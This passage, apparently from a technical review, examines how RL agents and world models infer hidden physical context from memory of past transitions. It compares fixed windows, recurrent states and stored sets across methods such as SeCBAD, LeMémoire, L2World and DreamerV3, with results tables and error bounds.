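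The upper reference may be unattainable. In a version of the game Battleship, Tao and colleagues distinguish an agent that sees every ship from one that remembers all its shots. Only the second is a fair target for an agent that relies on memory. Similarly, an agent that must infer a robot's payload cannot know it at the first step, so it may score below the true-context agent even with perfect inference.

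Finally, researchers should test whether the model uses the context it has inferred. Yan and colleagues gave frozen world models either 256 past transitions or none and compared their predictions on the same queries. The accuracy gain from those transitions grew by 34.5 percentage points in one environment and 75.7 in another between the smallest and largest training budgets. The environments and queries were the same at every budget, so a small gain can reflect an undertrained model rather than an environment where context has little to add. The gains depended on keeping each action paired with its true outcome, which is good evidence that the models used information about the dynamics. But lower prediction loss did not always make navigation more successful.

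As in Tan and colleagues' experiments, a good probe score cannot replace this test. In *UWM-JEPA* (2026), a linear probe recovered a hidden velocity equally well from two models' encodings, but the models' predictors behaved differently.

With these measurements, a small gap between an agent with an encoder and one without would be easier to interpret:

| Measurements | Likely meaning of a small gap |
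|---|---|
| Matched-query variation is low | One-step prediction barely tests inference; try other parameters, other states or a longer horizon |
| Matched-query variation is high but headroom is low | The state or action reveals the context, or a few contexts dominate the data |
| Headroom is high but the true context does not raise reward | One policy suits every context, or the agent cannot use the context |
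| Headroom is high and the true context raises reward | Both agents infer and use the context about equally well, or equally badly; their distance from the two reference agents shows which |

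## How much history is needed, and can it reveal dynamics absent from training?

An agent can infer hidden context only from the transitions its memory keeps. RMA's encoder reads the last 50 steps, DreamerV3 compresses the episode so far into a recurrent state, and some recent world models store the transitions themselves and reread them. In the experiments below, about ten transitions were often enough to identify a kind of physics seen in training, while a model of an unfamiliar building kept improving for a thousand steps. Physics absent from training is harder to identify, and success also depends on how varied the training environments were.

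### What each kind of memory keeps

| Memory | What it keeps | Work per step | After the context changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | The last K transitions | Constant | Old evidence is gone after K steps |
| Recurrent state | A summary of fixed size | Constant | Depends on what the network has learned to forget |
| Stored set | Every transition | Grows with the set, unless capped | Old evidence stays until something removes it |

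Using a window assumes that recent experience reveals the context, as Seo and colleagues state. A stored set of transitions avoids this assumption, but the model must then separate useful transitions from useless ones. *Context is Everything* (2022) picks transitions at random from the current environment, encodes each one separately, and either averages the results or passes them through a recurrent network. A plain average gives a less useful transition, such as a cart coasting, as much weight as a more useful one, such as a hard push. The resulting loss may be modest. When an average replaced the learned weights in LeMémoire, a world model with a stored set, success under combined changes fell by 3.1 percentage points.

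The amount of computation a stored set requires depends on how often the model reads it. *LeMémoire* describes a planner that reads the set once, compresses it to a context vector ĉ, and uses that vector to evaluate 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds of search. Planning took 0.64 seconds with or without the memory. Yan and colleagues' world model instead reads the stored transitions for every prediction. Their planner makes about 2,000 predictions before each action in a grid world, so with 256 stored transitions it makes about half a million comparisons per action. Reading the set once takes less computation, but ĉ must then contain everything the planner will need.

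### When the context changes mid-episode

Dynamics may change while the agent is acting, as when a robot steps from concrete onto ice or somebody loads it while it walks. Suppose the agent has pushed the 1 kg cart 20 times when its mass becomes 2 kg. The accumulated evidence for 1 kg averages 10 nats, and each new push removes about half a nat. An agent that assumes the mass is fixed therefore needs about 20 more pushes to return to even odds. An agent that uses only the last six pushes needs three, but it picks the wrong mass about one time in nine even if the mass never changes.

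A better belief allows for changes in the mass. If the mass has a 1% chance of switching at each push, the correct update first moves 1% of the probability on each mass to the other. The belief then never becomes too certain, and it typically returns to even odds after about seven pushes. A recurrent network could learn this update, but only if the context sometimes changes during training episodes, as it did in RMA's simulator. Standard domain randomisation does not train the network to make this update. *Dynamic Context Scheduling* (2026) varies the context within training episodes through sweeps, drifts, jumps and random walks, but it uses this variation as a training tool rather than a model of deployment, so it does not test how agents respond to a sudden change.

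Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *An Adaptive Deep RL Method for Non-Stationary Environments with Piecewise Stable Context*, built an agent that estimates when the current conditions began. Their method, SeCBAD, assumes that the context stays constant for a random period and then jumps to an unrelated value. It tracks the length G of the current segment:

p(Gₜ = i, data to t) = Σₖ p(Gₜ₋₁ = k, data to t − 1) · p(Gₜ = i | Gₜ₋₁ = k) · p(new transition | segment so far).

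At each step, the segment either grows by one or restarts at length 1. If the new transition fits the current segment badly, the probability of a restart rises. The agent then infers the context from only the most probable segment. But a full calculation needs a separate belief for every possible starting point, so the number of beliefs grows with the episode.

On five simulated locomotion tasks, SeCBAD earned more reward than VariBAD and a recurrent PPO policy. VariBAD's decoder must predict the whole episode from one vector, which Chen and colleagues think pushes the vector towards an average of the different segments. The recurrent policy did fairly well where a single transition reveals the context but fell behind where the evidence builds up over several steps. The hidden context in these tasks was a goal, direction or target speed, never a physical parameter. In a separate test, the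 agent controlled the bitrate of a video call over a network whose capacity changed abruptly. Over three training runs, SeCBAD performed nearly as well as an agent that could see the true network conditions. SeCBAD also had privileged information during training, when it learned from noisy readings of the hidden context.

World models raise an extra problem because the context could also change within an imagined trajectory. *Adaptive World Models* (2024) describes HiP-Dreamer, which extends Dreamer with an encoder that infers a context vector from a set of transitions and feeds it to the world model, the actor and the critic. HiP-Dreamer updates this vector while acting but uses a single sample of it for each imagined trajectory, so training in imagination never teaches the actor to respond to a change in context.

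Memory doesn't help if the agent's behaviour never exposes the change. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) changed the rules of simple grid worlds and let agents continue training. DreamerV2 recovered faster than PPO when a door needed a different key, and it also recovered when harmless lava became dangerous. But when dangerous lava became safe and opened a shortcut, DreamerV2 never found the shortcut. An agent that has learned to avoid lava collects no evidence that the lava has changed. These agents were updating their weights, but a recurrent state or a stored set would have received the same uninformative data.

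### A memory that persists across episodes

Most agents in this field clear their memory when an episode ends, even if the robot and the floor stay the same. MAMBA instead keeps its recurrent state across the attempts that make up a trial. LeMémoire stores every transition the agent has executed in its current "world", an environment with fixed hidden dynamics.

LeMémoire extends a type of world model called a JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), which predicts learned features of the next image instead of its pixels. The original predictor receives only the three most recent feature vectors and actions. LeMémoire adds a row to its memory after each action. The row contains the predictor's input, the features that followed, and the "surprise", which is how far the outcome differed from the prediction of a model trained only on the default physics. A reader network gives each row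 a learned weight, combines the rows and compresses the result to 16 numbers, from which it computes ĉ. The reader and predictor train together to minimise

L = ‖P(recent features and actions, ĉ) − next features‖².

In 80% of the training samples, the memory comes from the same world as the sequence to predict. In the rest, it is usually empty or from a different world. The training data must show which trajectories share a world, but need not include the physical parameters. However, the PushT model in the main results also used those parameters, through a teacher encoding like RMA's.

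*LeMémoire* tests its agent in 82 conditions: 32 in PushT, where a pusher must move a T-shaped block to a target position, 22 with a two-joint arm, and 28 with a robot arm that moves a cube. Some conditions stay within the training range. Others exceed it, such as a friction of 2.0 after training on 0 to 0.75. A third group adds changes absent from training, such as a tilted table, and a fourth combines two changes. The agent runs for 150 episodes in each condition, starting with an empty memory and keeping its weights fixed.

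The table gives success rates on PushT in percent.

| Method | In range | Out of range | Unseen kinds of change | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeMémoire | 86.3 | 72.3 | 84.5 | 53.2 |
| Same data, no memory | 56.3 | 50.3 | 66.5 | 32.0 |
| Memory left empty | 63.6 | 56.4 | 75.5 | 40.0 |
| Memory from another world | 58.1 | 60.9 | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| History encoder, current episode only | 69.3 | 58.8 | 75.0 | 39.1 |
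| History encoder, given all earlier episodes | 74.8 | 58.2 | 80.7 | 43.3 |
| Transitions collected before the task | 85.0 | 72.2 | 84.8 | 51.8 |
| Weight updates within each episode | 55.0 | 48.8 | 65.0 | 30.0 |

Adding memory to the model trained on varied physics raised its out-of-range success from 50.3% to 72.3%. About a third of this gain depended on the teacher, since a version trained without it reached 65.7%. The original model, trained only on the default physics, scored 54.3%, so training on varied physics without memory had lowered success. On a second JEPA model, the out-of-range score was 66.9% with memory, 66.2% for the original model and 54.7% for the one trained on varied physics without memory. Memory there mostly recovered the success lost by averaging over many worlds. The gains were more convincing on the two-joint arm, where the model with memory scored 62.3%, compared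 with 35.0% for the original and 23.1% for the one trained on varied physics without memory.

The planner uses what ĉ contains. On combined changes, it succeeded 19.8% of the time with a memory from the wrong world, compared with 40.0% with an empty memory. In another test, the developers held the starting state and commands fixed and changed only ĉ. Moving ĉ from the default world's value to the correct one more than halved the error in the predicted end of a push, while random changes of the same size left a larger error. A linear probe recovered damping from ĉ with an R² of 0.84 but could not recover friction.

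### How much history did LeMémoire need?

The history encoder in the table has the same architecture and training data as LeMémoire but uses only the current episode. It recovered between 33% and 47% of LeMémoire's gain over the model without memory. *LeMémoire* concludes that the advantage comes from experience kept across episodes.

The experiment's set-up qualifies this conclusion. A PushT episode lasts 50 simulator steps, each action takes five steps, and the planner executes five actions before it plans again. An episode therefore contains at most ten transitions and two plans. The history encoder's memory is empty for the first plan, so only the second can use evidence from the episode.

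When the two-joint arm planned again after every action, experience from earlier episodes still helped outside the training range. Clearing the memory between episodes lowered success there from 62.3% to 35.5%, but made almost no difference within the training range (86.3% against 87.2%). However, these episodes contain at most ten transitions, while a typical DreamerV3 episode has hundreds of steps.

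LeMémoire needed little history. In four PushT worlds with altered commands or a stronger pusher, the median error in the predicted end of a push was 31 pixels with an empty memory, 12 after one episode and 10 after 150. Reading only the last 50 transitions gave nearly the same success rate as reading them all. Transitions collected before the task worked equally well, although collecting as many as LeMémoire stored would take a robot about seven minutes in each world. LeMémoire seems to need only some informative transitions before the first plan, from any source.

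The reader must also have been trained on memories of this kind. When the history encoder received all earlier episodes at test time without retraining, it remained 3.8 to 14.1 points behind LeMémoire.

These results do not include a comparison with an RSSM. The underlying JEPA models take three feature vectors as input and have no recurrent state, and the history encoder is a set reader restricted to one episode. The most relevant comparison would be with an RSSM that carries its state from one episode to the next in the same world, which *LeMémoire* does not include.

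Keeping everything becomes a weakness when the world changes. In another PushT experiment, the physics switched every 25 episodes and nobody cleared the memory.

| Method | Episodes 1–5 after a switch | Episodes 16–25 after a switch | All episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 50 transitions | 52.5% | 71.5% | 66.3% |
| Full memory | 48.5% | 57.0% | 56.8% |
| No memory | 49.5% | 55.8% | 51.0% |
| Weight updates | 48.5% | 52.5% | 48.2% |

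The limited memory took about nine episodes to adapt fully, roughly the time needed to replace its contents. The developers suggest clearing it when prediction errors rise, somewhat like SeCBAD's restarts, but did not test this.

### Updating the weights instead

The weight updates in these tables come from AdaJEPA, which takes a gradient step on recent transitions after each plan and undoes the changes when the episode ends. On PushT it did no better than the same model without updates. Each PushT episode had only two plans, so only the second could benefit. AdaJEPA could update more often on the two-joint arm, where it planned after every action. There, it raised success in range from 70.8% to 79.1%, but made almost no difference out of range (22.7% against 23.1%).

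Keeping AdaJEPA's updates across episodes did not remove LeMémoire's advantage. In the LeMémoire experiments, carrying AdaJEPA's weights from one PushT episode to the next lowered success by 21 to 59 points. A version that also trained on a sample of all stored transitions avoided this drop but still reached only 48.8% success out of range. Repeated gradient steps on a few similar transitions can damage a model in ways that adding rows to a memory cannot.

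This doesn't rule out weight updates. AdaJEPA's own code raised success from 50.7% to 80.7% on the task it was designed for. JEPA-TTT keeps its updates and has 500 practice episodes in each world, but its code was not available for comparison. Gradient steps can also change any part of the model, whereas ĉ can select only among behaviours the predictor learned in training.

### Recognising an environment or learning a new one

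Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Context and Diversity Matter*, distinguish two ways in which a model with fixed weights can use its history. In environment recognition, the model has stored the dynamics of every training environment in its weights and uses the history D to decide which one it is in:

p(o′ | q, D) = Σₑ p(e | q, D) · pₑ(o′ | q).

Here e is a training environment, q is the current situation including the action, and o′ is the next observation. In environment learning, the model estimates the dynamics from the history itself:

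p(o′ | q, D) = p(q, o′ | D) / p(q | D).

In its simplest form, this means looking up how often o′ followed q.

Suppose a model trained only on 1 kg and 2 kg carts is tested on a 3 kg cart. A push of 1 N changes this cart's speed by 0.033 m/s. A model that can only recognize carts from its training identifies it as the 2 kg cart and predicts 0.050 m/s, and more pushes don't correct the error. A model that averages the measured speed changes approaches 0.033 m/s, with a standard error of 0.005 m/s after 100 pushes. But a simple average of the 1 N results doesn't predict the effect of a 2 N push.

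Wang and colleagues derive an upper bound on the error of each method, measured as the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event:

recognition error ≤ min[ α(N − 1) / (3√T), largest distance between training environments ] + distance to the closest learned environment,

learning error ≤ √( 2 · |O| · |S| · |A| · ln(4|O|/δ) / T ).

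N is the number of training environments, T is the length of the history, and α describes how unevenly the environments differ. |O|, |S| and |A| are the numbers of possible observations, states and actions. The second bound holds with probability 1 − δ. The derivation assumes that |O|, |S| and |A| are finite, that the model identifies the current state perfectly, and that the history covers all states and actions evenly.

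The last term of the recognition bound does not shrink as the history grows, which is the problem in the 3 kg cart example. The learning bound has no such term, but it increases with the complexity of the environment. Wang and colleagues conclude that learning is the better choice when there are many simple training environments, and recognition when there are a few complex ones.

The bounds are too loose to show how much history a real agent needs. For a fully observed grid of 100 cells with four actions and δ = 0.05, the learning bound falls below 1 (the largest possible error) only after about 700,000 steps, and the theorem requires a history of more than six million steps. Comparing two upper bounds also does not establish which method a network will adopt.

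The distinction also omits an important intermediate case. A model trained on carts of many masses could learn that acceleration equals force divided by mass, then use the history to estimate only the current cart's mass. It would predict the 3 kg cart's acceleration correctly for any force, without having trained on that mass and without learning the physics from scratch. Most of the context encoders described so far aim for something like this.

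Wang and colleagues' cart-pole experiments are consistent with their theory. They varied gravity, pole length and the masses of the cart and pole, and trained models on 1, 4, 16 or 8,000 environments, using the same total amount of data each time. The model trained on four environments predicted well in those four and much worse in new ones. An early checkpoint of that model did better in new environments than the fully trained version. Long training on too few environments therefore made the model rely on recognition. The model trained on 8,000 environments from the widest range generalised best, although it needed more than ten steps of history to overtake the four-environment model.

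On 130 new cart-poles, the models were also compared with a baseline that predicts using the true dynamics of the closest training environment. The four-environment model's errors ranged up to about the baseline's error. Models trained on more environments had errors clearly below it, which they could not have achieved just by recognizing the closest training environment. However, the best model was tested on new environments inside its training range, and an equally large training set from a narrower range gave worse results. This is therefore evidence for interpolation more than for learning entirely new physics.

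### A longer test that includes Dreamer

Wang and colleagues also tested next-image prediction in random mazes, where the model must learn the layout, textures and camera position. The table gives the prediction accuracy in mazes absent from training, measured as peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. A 3 dB increase means the squared error has halved. L2World is their model, and Dreamer is DreamerV3's world model without its policy.

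| Model | Training mazes | Steps per recording | After 10 steps | After 100 | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2World | 32,000 | 10,000 | 21.2 | 23.2 | 24.7 | 24.7 |
| L2World | 32,000 | 100 | 19.2 | 19.6 | 20.3 | 20.3 |
| L2World | 128 | 10,000 | 19.4 | 21.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Dreamer | 32,000 | 10,000 | 20.5 | 21.4 | 22.7 | 22.1 |
| Dreamer | 128 | 10,000 | 14.5 | 14.1 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

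Dreamer's recurrent state kept collecting useful information for about 1,000 steps. L2World ended with a little over half of Dreamer's squared error, so its memory was better for this purpose. But the training data affected Dreamer's error more than this difference in design did. When Dreamer was trained on only 128 mazes, its predictions in new mazes got worse as the history grew.

These results probably overstate the history needed to infer hidden physics, because a maze contains far more to remember than a robot's payload does. They also show that a model's memory may not work as well on histories longer than those it trained on. L2World trained on 2,000-step recordings of simulated homes, and its accuracy fell from 24.9 dB after 1,000 steps to 23.0 dB after 10,000.

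### New combinations of familiar rules

Yan and colleagues tested whether past transitions can reveal dynamics that no training environment had. In their MechanismGrid environment, hidden rules alter the effect of each command. For example, one rule turns every movement by 90° and another adds wind. They trained the model on nine rules separately, then tested it on ten unseen pairs of rules with its weights frozen. The model predicted the next state correctly in 31.6% of cases with no history and in 69.3% with a history of 256 transitions from random actions.

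Recognition alone cannot explain this result. A mixture of the "turned" and "windy" predictions gives some probability to each of two wrong destinations, but none to the cell that the two rules produce together. The model must have combined the rules somehow. But both rules appeared in training, so the test does not show that the model could learn an entirely new one.

Further tests changed what the history contained. These used a separate set of models and a shorter limit on navigation.

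| History (256 transitions) | Prediction accuracy | Navigation success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | 7.7% |
| Correct rules, same map | 69.1% | 42.3% |
| Correct rules, different map | 69.1% | 40.8% |
| Wrong rules, same map | 22.0% | 2.4% |
| One transition repeated | 36.8% | 8.2% |
| Correct rules, order reversed | 69.1% | 42.3% |

The model learned the environment's rules but not its map, and it needed varied transitions, not just a large number of them. It again performed worse with a history from the wrong environment than with no history.

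In an experiment with continuous physics, the model was trained on a point mass whose motor multiplied forces by ±2 or ±3, then tested on factors of 4 and −4. With 256 transitions of history, it picked the correct next image from 64 candidates in 32.9% of cases, up from 11.7% without history. Navigation success rose from 10% to 53% for one factor and from 22% to 48% for the other. History therefore helped outside the training range, although about two thirds of the image predictions were still wrong.

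Higher average accuracy can also hide a dangerous error. Another test used a rule absent from training that blocked horizontal movement in certain rows. With 256 transitions, overall accuracy rose from 66.8% to 87.3%, but accuracy where the rule should have stopped the agent fell from 52.6% to 0.4%, because the model predicted that the agent would pass through.

### More training does not always improve control

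More pretraining generally made the same 256 transitions more useful for prediction, though most of these results come from one training run per budget.

Navigation did not improve as steadily. In MechanismGrid, the benefit of the history peaked at 45.9 points and fell to 26.6 at the largest budget. Over the same budgets, the error in the predicted features rose for unseen pairs but fell for the training rules, which Yan and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The benefit still declined when they gave the planner exact distances to the goal, so prediction errors probably caused the decline.

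The problem was different in KeyDoor, a second environment in which the agent must also fetch a key. The predictions were good enough, but the planner evaluated them using inaccurate learned distance estimates. Exact distances raised success to nearly 100% at large budgets, well above the rate with the learned estimates.

### Where the context encoder ends

Attention over past transitions makes it harder to separate context encoders from world models. LeMémoire still has a recognisable encoder, because its reader produces one ĉ that a separate predictor uses for every candidate action. In Yan and colleagues' model, the current observation and action determine which stored transitions receive weight. A prediction about moving left can therefore draw on different transitions from a prediction about moving right, and the model never computes a single vector that describes the environment.

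L2World is closer to a recurrent model. It uses a form of attention that can process long stretches of a recording in parallel during training. At run time, the same calculation updates a fixed-size memory, so each step takes the same amount of computation. L2World has no separate encoder, yet its memory outperformed Dreamer's in the mazes. A fair comparison with DreamerV3 would therefore need to vary separately how much history the memory keeps, whether it compresses that history before or after receiving the current action, and which loss trains it.
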